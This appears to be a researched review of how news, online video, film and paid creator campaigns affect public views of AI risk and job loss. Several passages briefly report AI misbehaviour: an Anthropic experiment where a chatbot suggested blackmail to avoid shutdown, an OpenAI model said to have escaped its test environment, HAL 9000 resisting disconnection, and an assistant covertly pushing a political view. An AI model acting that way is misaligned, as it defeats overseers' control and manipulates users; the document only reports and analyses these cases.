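Later studies suggest that journalists have become more critical of AI, or at least that they were never as enthusiastic as their critics claimed. An analysis of the *New York Times*, a Dutch paper and a Brazilian one from June 2020 to September 2023, described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, found more critical reporting than expected alongside fascination with ChatGPT. By 2024, American legacy media were covering fears about disinformation, job loss, bias, environmental costs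 and existential risk, according to *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* most often discussed generative AI's effects on society and the economy. Their readers have therefore probably seen much more about AI's effects on work than about the risk of extinction.

Journalists in Britain have also tended to describe generative AI as human-like. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) did not find this frame in coverage of an earlier technology, big data. Describing AI this way could make rogue AI easier to imagine, even when the article is only about a chatbot writing poems.

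### AI on YouTube and TikTok

Online videos about AI are mostly about using it. *Memes > Doom*, a study by the newsletter Free Systems, analysed about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026 with more than 2 billion total views. The team searched for keywords associated with positive or negative feelings about AI and transcribed the speech in each video with Whisper. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, then classified the videos in several passes. The first removed irrelevant videos and judged the stance of the rest, the second rechecked those judgements more strictly, and the last gave each video a topic. The team set the cut-offs by checking samples by hand and also watched many of the videos.

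Free Systems calls the two stances "adopting" and "resisting" instead of positive and negative, because a video can show someone using AI without praising it. Adopting videos outnumbered resisting ones by about three to one. The team weighted topics by views within each group. The estimates in the last column assume that the three-to-one ratio also holds for views, with adopting videos receiving 75% of views and resisting videos 25%.

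| Stance | Topic | Share of views within the group | Approximate share of all views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting | Memes and effects | 43% | 32% |
| | Careers and productivity | 25% | 19% |
| | Creative tools | 15% | 11% |
| | Education and learning | 8% | 6% |
| | AI companions | 4% | 3% |
| | Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | 1% |
| Resisting | Creative theft | 22% | 6% |
| | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% | 5% |
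| | Job displacement | 13% | 3% |
| | General hatred of AI | 13% | 3% |
| | Existential risk | 8% | 2% |
| | Energy and data centres | 6% | 2% |

Existential risk therefore accounts for about 2% of all views (8% of a quarter), or some 40 million. Many of the most popular videos on the subject were clips of well-known figures such as Geoffrey Hinton or summaries of their views, and some came from people who consider AI demonic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that campaigners also pay for some videos of this kind. Ordinary users seem to have made few popular warnings of their own.

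Opposition to AI art looks more like a grassroots movement. Opponents share hashtags such as #noAI, encourage each other to commission human artists and coordinate requests to have AI-made work taken down. In videos about job loss, creators may describe being replaced themselves, or blame Mark Zuckerberg or Silicon Valley by name. These videos, particularly on TikTok, often focus on manual and service jobs, whereas AI companies mostly warn about office work. Many creators speak on behalf of young people, with lines such as "our generation is cooked".

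*Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025), an earlier study of YouTube, found a similar pattern. Videos about creative, entertaining or practical uses of AI tended to draw more views, likes and comments, while technical and future-oriented videos appealed to a niche audience. People were more interested in privacy, job displacement and misinformation than in distant possibilities.

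### How far to trust the three-to-one ratio

Two choices by Free Systems could have tilted the ratio. The first is the list of keywords, since a search with more terms of praise than complaint will find more praise. *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers* (2026), a TikTok study about fear of certain foods, also selected videos by keyword and reports that its sample is not random. The second choice is the use of a language model, whose mistakes, the study reports, tend to make groups look more alike than they are. Such mistakes would usually make a lopsided ratio look more even, so they are less worrying here than the keywords.

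The other choice was to count memes as adoption. A commenter on the study objected that this confuses a video's form with its message, because someone can use AI to make a clip of dancing pandas without having any opinion about AI. Memes and effects make up 43% of the adopting group, so leaving them out lowers the ratio from 3:1 to about 1.7:1. Leaving out creative tools as well lowers it to about 1.3:1. Adoption still leads, but different keywords might reverse the result.

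View counts also don't measure approval. Another reader pointed out that a video with 2 million views counts as adoption even if its comments are full of complaints about "AI slop". YouTube and TikTok choose much of what people see, and people also watch things they dislike. This reader suspected that the ratio reflects creators' incentive to make cheap videos with AI more than it reflects public opinion. Both platforms also count views from around the world, so the audience isn't purely American.

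The 2% estimate for existential risk is even rougher, because it combines a three-to-one ratio that appears to count videos with topic shares that count views. If resisting videos averaged twice as many views as adopting ones, they would have 40% of all views, and existential risk would have about 3%. Free Systems also assigns only 81% of the resisting group's views to a named topic, so the remainder could include a little more material about existential risk.

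Counting views also understates how much time people spend on long videos. Someone who watches an hour of an interview with Hinton adds one view, the same as someone who watches a ten-second video of a panda. If people spent ten minutes on the average video about existential risk and one minute on the average video about anything else, a 2% share of views would be 17% of viewing time. Long interviews may therefore matter more than the sample suggests, at least for the minority who watch them.

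The balance can also change quickly. In September 2026, after Free Systems had collected its sample, a single resignation post received more than 100 million views within days (Fortune, 2026). That is over twice the estimated total views of all the videos about existential risk in the sample.

### How gloomy polls and cheerful videos can both be accurate

Videos embracing AI can do well even though 52% of Americans tell Pew they are more concerned than excited about it, because view counts include everything people watch, for any reason, while a poll records each person's overall judgement once. Someone might watch three funny AI clips and one angry video about stolen art, then tell Pew that AI mostly worries them. If everyone did this, views would favour adoption three to one, yet the poll would show that everyone was concerned.

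Polls and videos also tend to cover different subjects. Most adopting videos show what AI can do for one person, such as finding a job or editing a film. Pew and YouGov both found that people are less pessimistic about AI's effects on themselves than about its effects on society.

Worry may draw people to some of the videos counted as adoption. Videos about careers and productivity had nearly six times the reach of videos about job displacement, but a job seeker who thinks AI is shrinking the job market has a good reason to watch a video about using AI to apply faster. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, fake video and audio worried Americans more than any other danger from AI. Some viewers see a convincing AI-made clip as a joke, while others see it as evidence of how good fakes have become.

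The amount of video about a topic is also a poor guide to how much it worries people. Creative theft is the top topic in the resisting group, which fits young adults' pessimism about the creative arts in Annenberg's surveys. But energy and data centres get only about 2% of all views, and more under-30s expected AI to harm the environment than the arts. Young people's concern about climate change may have carried over to AI without many videos to prompt it.

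### Film and television

Catastrophe is more prominent in films about AI than in news and online video. Skynet starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* series, and a rogue AI infiltrates the world's intelligence agencies in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023). But many fictional machines are friendly, such as the droids of *Star Wars* and the android Data in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. People may remember the villains better, so we can't tell from famous examples how often screenwriters make AI dangerous. A fair estimate would require coding each machine's role in a large sample of films and programmes, selected without regard to how they portray AI.

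The best-known film plots only partly match the specialists' argument. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL 9000 turns on the crew when they plan to disconnect it, because it believes this would endanger the mission. That is close to the specialists' warning about a system that pursues a goal and can't be stopped. But films often add consciousness, hatred or an army of robots, none of which the argument requires. People who reject the idea of a machine that hates humans may therefore think they have rejected the specialists' argument.

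Job loss is harder to turn into a thriller, though it has inspired comedy. In *Desk Set* (1957), researchers at a television network fear that a new computer will replace them, but they keep their jobs.

Documentaries can put the specialists themselves on screen. *The AI Doc*, released in 2026, interviewed a wide range of them. In an angry review, *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) objected that the film gave similar standing as experts to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. The complaint has some force as a point about Yudkowsky's credentials, but it is a weaker argument for leaving out the warning, since Hinton, whose scientific credentials are beyond dispute, also takes extinction seriously.

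Some social media posts about real events also draw on fiction. One of the TikTok videos that Free Systems cites warned about Mythos, an Anthropic model that had gone viral as too dangerous to release. The video's creator illustrated the story with Ultron, the robot that tries to exterminate humanity in a 2015 *Avengers* film.

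## Does media exposure change what people think about AI?

Headlines about AI catastrophe make people slightly more likely to believe in the danger, at least for a few minutes. The evidence that everyday news, video and film have changed opinion is weaker. In some surveys, the people who follow the most news are the most enthusiastic about AI.

Studying media content can't show whether it changes what people think about AI. Rutgers' *Samuel and Colleagues Examine the Rise of AI Phobia* (2025) describes an analysis of nearly 70,000 headlines that attributes negative views of AI to alarmist language in the news. Headlines contain no information about their readers, so the analysis relies on earlier research for the claim that such headlines influence them.

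### Surveys of media habits

Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025), in *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, surveyed 1,000 American adults in August 2023, recruited by quota rather than at random. They found that 83% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could spread misinformation in the 2024 election. The odds of concern were 1.28 times as high for each step up a seven-point scale of how often people saw news about AI, and 1.47 times as high for people who got AI news from television. Having used tools such as ChatGPT made no detectable difference.

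Odds are the number of concerned people divided by the number of unconcerned people. If 80% of people who don't get AI news from television are concerned, the odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying by 1.47 gives odds of 5.9 to 1 for people who do, so about 85% of them are concerned, a difference of roughly five percentage points. The true difference could be between half a point and nine points.

The link may not be specific to television, either. The link with print was nearly as strong, at 1.43, but not statistically significant, probably because fewer people get AI news from print. Yan and colleagues also counted people who answered "don't know" as unconcerned. They were 7% of the sample but more than two-fifths of the unconcerned group, so part of the link may only mean that people who follow the news are more likely to have an opinion.

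Other surveys link media use to support for AI. *How the Public Makes Sense of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 1,206 American adults by Choi, Lee and colleagues, found that those who got more information about AI from the media supported it more strongly, particularly if they felt more anger and less hope about it. An earlier survey by Brewer and colleagues, in March 2020, asked 1,936 Americans for the first thing that came to mind about AI. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention its benefits to society, and also more likely to mention its dangers. Such people could sound more worried in a survey about misinformation and more supportive in one about developing AI, so the surveys' differing findings could both be right.

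None of these links proves that media use changed anyone's mind. Causation could run the other way, because someone who already worries about AI has a reason to look for news about it. People also choose media for reasons connected with their views. Someone who loves gadgets will read technology news and like AI, and would probably like AI just as much without reading that news.

Age can create a link between media exposure and concern about AI even if exposure has no effect. Suppose that 90% of people over 65 and 80% of everyone else are worried, whatever they watch. If half of television viewers but only a fifth of non-viewers are over 65, then 85% of viewers and 82% of non-viewers will be worried.

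Yan and colleagues adjusted for age but not for interest in politics, which could make people both watch more television news and worry more about an election. The link with television news was strongest among people aged 65 and over, whom their sample underrepresents. The link also may not hold for fear of catastrophe. People over 65 watch the most television news, but they were the least afraid of extinction in an April 2023 YouGov poll.

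Interviewing the same people twice makes reverse causation less likely. Brewer and colleagues re-interviewed 1,205 of their respondents six months later. Among people who had started with similar views of AI, those who followed technology news almost every day ended up 0.3 points more supportive on a five-point scale than those who rarely followed it. Coverage was mostly positive at the time, so readers may have absorbed its tone. But enthusiasts could also have grown more enthusiastic for other reasons.

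### Science fiction

Films and television dramas seem to give people images of AI more than opinions about it. When Brewer and colleagues asked people for their first thoughts about AI, 11% mentioned science fiction, including 35 people who mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet. But people who watched more science fiction did not support AI any more or less than others of similar background, and their views did not change any differently over the next six months.

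People who watched a lot of science fiction and also followed technology news became more supportive of AI, while those who watched a lot of it and often talked about technology became less supportive. These two combinations and a third, talking about technology and following news about it, together explained less than 1% of the variation in people's later views. An earlier experiment cited by Brewer and colleagues also suggests that fiction influences views in combination with other messages. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw menacing images, such as Skynet, together with text about AI running out of control.

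*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a spring 2020 survey of 1,222 people in the United States. About 19% thought AI could take over the world, and about half thought it could replace human jobs. People who said they learned about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to expect a takeover.

Nader and colleagues reported that belief in an AI takeover was more common among people who considered fictional AI realistic. By their published counts, 24% of the 455 people in that group thought AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of the 175 who considered it unrealistic. With groups of this size, a five-point gap could easily be chance. The groups differed more on whether AI could replace jobs, with 54% of the first group and 69% of the second saying it could. Even a large gap would be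 hard to interpret, because someone who already believes AI could take over will naturally find *The Terminator* more realistic.

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*, apply cultivation theory to AI that could match people at almost any mental task. They distinguish cognitive from emotional pathways for both news and entertainment. Earlier studies did not, so they may have missed cases where, for example, a film made viewers uneasy about AI without changing what they expected it to do.

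### Following readers over time

The most careful study of ordinary news reading is *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Amsterdam. The researchers repeatedly questioned the same Dutch adults during 2023 and collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from the outlets they might read, to find out whether the news was causing a moral panic, meaning a burst of public alarm out of proportion to the threat.

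Each person's estimated exposure to ChatGPT coverage was the number of days a week they read each outlet multiplied by the number of ChatGPT articles it had published in the four weeks before the interview, added up across all outlets. To measure the tone of what people saw, each outlet's result was also multiplied by a score that ran from −1 if every sentence about ChatGPT was negative to +1 if every sentence was positive.

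People who saw more coverage learned about ChatGPT sooner. Among people who had not heard of it at one interview, a predicted 54% of those with high exposure had heard of it by the next, compared with 45% of those with low exposure. Awareness in the whole sample rose from 56% early in the year to 88% by the autumn.

The tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on opinion. The average rating of ChatGPT was 3.6 at both the start and the end of the study, on a seven-point scale from making society worse to making it better. People who saw more negative coverage did not become more negative, after adjusting for their earlier opinions. The margin of error leaves room only for a small effect, not much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary).

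The true effect could be somewhat larger than the estimate. Dubèl and colleagues knew which outlets people usually read but not which articles, and that imprecision tends to make real effects harder to detect. The tone of the coverage also hardly changed during the year, so readers had little change to respond to. A study of ChatGPT's effect on society in general also may not show how people respond to warnings about extinction or job loss.

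### Headlines about extinction

Experiments avoid the problem of people choosing their own media, because researchers decide at random who sees what. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 British people from an online panel. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading differed in content but not in style.

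The table shows how the answers of people who read about existential risk differed from those of the control group.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
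| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they tested 69 hypotheses, and three or four would meet that threshold by luck alone.

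The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm, and the result held up when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the experiment. The effect was small, a rise of 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% of the scale's range. Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, so some may have decided that AI could end humanity without thinking that it probably would.

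After reading the headlines, people still rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm, though similar in impact if it happened. Five headlines are only a small amount of exposure, and a long interview or documentary could have a larger effect. But people in an experiment read more attentively than people scrolling on a phone, and they answer the questions immediately afterwards.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

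Critics often say that warnings about extinction distract from the harm AI is already doing. Experts raised this worry in interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

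*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into two steps. First, the talk has to cause something, such as more hype and investment or greater prominence for technology executives. Then that result has to draw attention away from present harms. The first step is doubtful for investment, because the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the talk of extinction. The second step is more plausible when the executives who gain prominence resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves instead. Warnings that deal only with imaginary future systems and explicitly play down current problems could also distract people.

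One of Hoes and Gilardi's results supports the critics. In the second study, headlines about existential risk lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance. In the third study, the rating rose slightly. Weighted equally, the two studies show an average fall of about 0.15 points, which could be chance. On the other two measures, people who read about extinction became, if anything, more worried about immediate harms.

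This is good evidence that warnings about extinction don't make people dismiss present harms, but weaker evidence about which harms people think of unprompted. Participants rated harms that the researchers had named, and naming a harm reminds people of it. Rethink Priorities found that few people name AI as a cause of extinction when they have to write in their own answers, and people could likewise forget present harms after reading an article about extinction. A better test would be to have people read such an article and then list AI's dangers in their own words.

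Institutions could become distracted without anyone worrying less. A minister who spends a week preparing for a summit on extinction has a week less to spend on biased hiring software, even if the minister cares equally about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, research funding and regulators. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present ones.

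Polling adds a little evidence against the idea that warnings of catastrophe distract people from other concerns about AI. Between 2024 and 2026, while those warnings continued, a growing share of Americans told Pew that AI would reduce the number of jobs. Something else could have raised that share, but its effect would have had to be larger than that of any distraction.

### Arguments, talks and a control about music

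A live event seems to have had a larger effect than headlines, but the study of it had no control group. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

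Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change, because people chose from wide bands and the median moved up one band. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

The audience was far from typical. In Rethink Priorities' American survey, the public's median estimate was about 15%, though the question was different. People who expected to agree with Soares were probably more likely to come, and may have felt some pressure to agree afterwards, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. Counting them as unchanged would lower the average rise from 6.4 points to about 4.4. A control group that attended a talk on another subject and answered the same questions twice would have shown how much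 people's estimates change without any argument about AI.

In a pilot study, Wilson gave people a three-minute article about superintelligence, and 52% said afterward that they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe. This result is hard to interpret without a comparison group that read a different article, because people often report more concern after reading almost anything on the subject.

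In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the research group AI Impacts showed people various arguments that AI might threaten humanity, plus a control, presented the same way, which argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. The music argument was third worst at raising people's estimates of the danger, but people rated it third most compelling. Overall, it performed much like the others. In the largest round, the arguments raised people's estimates only slightly more often than they lowered them.

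Some people may have rated the music argument highly because AI will contribute to music, even though they saw no connection to extinction. That does not explain why some people raised their estimates of the danger after reading it. Part of any argument's effect may come from telling people that it is an argument for danger, or from making them think about the question again.

*Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* describes an experiment in which 170 Americans read either about platforms where AI agents talk to each other with little human involvement, or about uses of AI that serve people. The first group then rated AI as more of an existential threat, mainly because of heavy AI users' responses. The article about helpful uses may have reassured the second group, so the difference between the groups could overstate how much the first article frightened people. With about 85 people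 in each group, only a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations or more would have been statistically significant. Because of this threshold, small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it.

### Job loss and campaign messages

Telling people that AI will arrive soon makes them only slightly more worried about their jobs. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 American adults. People read forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at different dates, from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that earlier dates slightly increased worry about losing work to AI but did not significantly change views on government safety nets. Because the experiment compared forecasts with different dates, it shows the effect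 of the date more than the effect of hearing about job loss at all.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers, who work for campaign groups and a think tank, use the results to argue that campaigns should concentrate on everyday harms.

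They give three reasons why warnings about extinction fail. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and take less interest in dangers unconnected to their own experience. The first reason fits Hoes and Gilardi's results poorly. If reminders of death made most people dismiss the message, belief in existential harm should have stayed the same or fallen after the headlines, but it rose. The third reason is more convincing, because someone can accept that extinction is possible without seeing anything to do about it, whereas a parent can respond to a warning about chatbots and children the same evening.

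A campaign may be able to discuss both current and catastrophic dangers. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August, in which people recorded their reactions to messages about AI as they heard them. One story in support of safety rules was effective with conservative and liberal men and women. It began with current problems such as jobs and privacy, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, and ended with possible catastrophes. Engagious did not use a randomised control group, so we can't tell whether the order mattered or whether including the catastrophes helped.

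### Do the effects last?

Hoes and Gilardi questioned people right after they read the headlines, and Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience the same evening. The best evidence on how long such effects last comes from experiments on other topics, most of which used conversations with chatbots.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a model that was trying to persuade them. A month later, 36% to 42% of the model's effect on their views remained. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers went back to 2,782 people five to ten months after a similar conversation. The researchers found that 14% of the AI's effect remained, and they could no longer detect any effect from human persuaders.

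If the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines faded at the same rate, a rise of 0.28 points would shrink to between 0.10 and 0.12 after a month, and to about 0.04 after the longer period. The headlines' effect could fade faster, because a conversation lasts longer than a few headlines and requires people to respond. But people see more than one warning. If each exposure left 14% of its effect behind and these remainders added up, seven exposures would together leave an effect about as large as the initial effect of one.

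The effects of repeated exposure don't always build up in this way. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which people used an AI assistant for everyday purposes while it subtly promoted a position on universal basic income. Their views changed little over the eight weeks, whereas one open conversation on the subject in a survey moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. People may pay less attention to arguments that turn up while they are doing something else, which is also how most young adults come across political news. Experiments in which people read a warning and immediately answer questions about it probably overstate the warning's effect in daily life.

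### Whose views change?

It is unclear whether people who know little about AI are easier to influence. At the Harvard event, estimates rose by an average of 12 points among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, and by three points among those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs. Barisione, Rama and Marolla (2025), in *Between AI fear and digital agency*, found a similar pattern in an experiment with 1,800 people, who became more sensitive to the risks of generative AI after seeing political content related to it, especially if they knew less about the technology. The result was the opposite in the experiment on AI-only social media, where heavy users reacted most, but that experiment had about a tenth as many participants.

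People over 65 have heard less about AI than younger people, so if newcomers do react most, that could help explain why fear of extinction has grown in this age group since 2023. It would not explain why the fear fell among adults under 30. Warnings might have lost their effect on young people who had already heard them, but then their fear should have stayed level.

There is little experimental evidence that the left and right respond differently to messages about AI. Engagious and Trippenbach and colleagues both found messages that worked across groups, but neither result shows that liberals and conservatives would change their views by the same amount.

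### What this means for the accounts of opinion change

The results fit Scheufele and Tewksbury's view that mere exposure can make people think about a subject, but framing affects them only if they pay attention. In the Netherlands, more coverage made more people aware of ChatGPT, but the tone of the coverage had no visible effect, possibly because people skipped many of the articles. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, participants were shown the headlines, and the content did affect their views.

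But awareness is only the first part of agenda-setting. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which people considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. More than two years of heavy coverage had not put AI near the top of the list, though we would need earlier surveys to tell whether it had moved up.

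Cultivation theory, which holds that a lifetime of viewing shapes opinion, fits the evidence less well. It predicts that people who watched a lot of television or science fiction would already have differed from light viewers when Brewer and colleagues first interviewed them, but neither habit was significantly related to support for AI after adjusting for background. Conversation did not predict a change in opinion by itself either, which counts against a simple two-step flow. But talking about technology was associated with growing support among people who followed technology news and falling support among people who watched science fiction, so conversation may strengthen impressions people have picked up elsewhere.

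These studies provide much less evidence about elite cues, social amplification and availability cascades. Soares's audience heard one speaker, so we can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the person making them. People who read five headlines alone in an online survey don't see how friends, politicians or employers react to them. If people take a warning seriously mainly because others do, experiments like these will underestimate the effect of a widely discussed warning.

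## Who carries the warnings to a general audience, and who pays?

Warnings about AI catastrophe start with a fairly small group of specialists. Since 2025, donors who share their fears have paid creators to spread the warnings, while groups allied with the AI industry have paid other creators to promote American AI and warn about China. Both sides know roughly how many people they reach, but hardly anyone has measured whether those people change their minds.

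### Researchers and reporters

Researchers sometimes reach the public without help. IBTimes UK's *100 Million Views* (2026) is named for the audience of one Anthropic researcher's resignation post in September 2026. But most researchers are used to talking to each other. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an event in Berkeley, California, where Jeffrey Ladish told creators that the field's technical terms mean nothing to outsiders. Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, had more success saying "I think we might all die" to strangers in bars and airports.

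The specialists who issue these warnings don't speak for their whole field. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. There is also little evidence that hearing from a specialist changes minds, since the survey of Nate Soares's audience at Harvard had no control group.

Researchers have studied reporters more, but have found small or undetectable effects on opinion. People who worry about AI fund some reporters. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* says that its publisher runs the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists and pays for them to work in major newsrooms. News organisations also have ties to AI companies. The Washington Post, which produced the story about Ladish's event, has a content partnership with OpenAI. Neither arrangement proves that anyone slanted a story, but readers need to know about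 both to judge for themselves.

A warning can also change as people repeat it. In an experiment at Anthropic, a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about this that flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. In the documentary *The AI Doc*, Ladish says that the model learned to blackmail "on its own". Weiss-Blatt objects that the researchers had put the model under heavy pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before getting that result. Ladish's statement is defensible, since nobody had trained the model to blackmail, but viewers who hear nothing about the set-up will probably think the behaviour was more spontaneous than it was.

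### Paying for a creator's audience

The view counts for ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of extinction, show why advocates turned to creators. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTuber drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

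Sponsors don't necessarily win over the creators they pay. Hank Green, the author and YouTuber behind SciShow, told reporters that he takes the warnings seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He has also interviewed critics of AI hype in unsponsored videos on his personal channel. His regular viewers may therefore end up with a milder view than ControlAI would like.

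The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects by creators since 2025, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. Another programme, the Frame Fellowship, supports experienced creators for eight weeks. At least 60% of their posts during that time must be about AI's effects on society, which can mean workplace automation as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about jobs to a TikTok audience that is about 70% women. People who set out to spread warnings of extinction therefore also add to what the public hears about job loss.

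### What AI in Context cost

The most detailed accounts come from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and encourages people to work on AI risk. In 2025 it launched AI in Context, a YouTube channel that makes cinematic documentaries. The first video dramatised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies lose control of their systems within a few years. The second was about Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which had called itself "MechaHitler". The table shows the results up to December 2025.

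| | First video | Second video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Staff time | about 450 hours | about 450 hours (assumed equal to the first) |
| Total cost, including staff | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

*New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) reports that the two videos had passed 10 million and 3 million views by March 2026. Their total costs depend on how one values staff time. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch) puts the first video's total at $126,000 rather than $160,000. Either figure is low for the size of the audience. Abramovitch estimates that a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement costs $8 million and reaches 120 million Americans, or about $8 per hour watched. The makers had expected the first video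 to get only 15,000 to 50,000 views, and the second cost more but drew less than a third as many views as the first.

The makers say they can't yet tell how much effect the videos have. They have little data on who is watching or whether viewers do anything differently afterwards, and they haven't decided which outcome to measure. YouTube tracks views, minutes watched and likes, but not what viewers believed beforehand. The makers guess that an hour of watching could be worth anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. On that estimate, the first video cost between 33 cents and $33 for the equivalent of an hour's reading.

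National polls are too imprecise to fill the gap. Suppose half of the first video's 10 million views came from different American adults, and one in ten of them went from unconcerned to concerned. The national share would rise by about 0.2 percentage points, far less than the margin of error in even a large poll.

Abramovitch tried to compare channels by more than audience size. The method multiplies minutes watched by weights for how influential the viewers are, how well the video conveys an important message, and how far the evaluator agrees with it. It then divides by the cost. Good channels scored between 150 and 300 adjusted minutes per dollar.

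The ranking is fragile because the weights are personal judgements and some of the data were wrong. One creator replied that the correct costs and viewing times would raise their score from 18 to 389, and added that some podcasts buy advertising to increase their view counts. The weights also favour a goal other than changing lay opinion. Abramovitch gave the YouTuber Robert Miles a high audience weight because several people credited his videos with their careers in AI safety. Their accounts are a good reason to fund someone who recruits specialists, but weak evidence of what an ordinary viewer takes away.

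### A month in Berkeley

One unusual attempt to create new messengers was Plz Don't Kill Us, a July 2026 training programme that Transformer visited. Nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, lived rent-free at a conference centre in Berkeley. They had to post at least one short video a day, and anyone who missed a deadline had to leave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares heads, paid part of the cost, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was one of the visiting mentors.

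The organisers did not require anyone to post about AI. They wanted creators to build an audience by being themselves and hoped some would come to care about the danger. They also wanted a network of well-known people they could call on later. Ronny Fernandez, one of the organisers, said it takes real effort to stop such a programme from becoming an "indoctrination camp".

The results were mixed. Avalon Warren, who had 1.3 million followers for videos about hair, make-up and fashion, posted about a security breach involving OpenAI, which is close to what the organisers had hoped for. But in the most successful AI video that Transformer describes, which more than 6 million people watched, the science communicator Avisha NessAiver argued that claims about data centres' water use were misinformation. The programme's most viewed video was a joke about friendship, and most participants had no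 hit.

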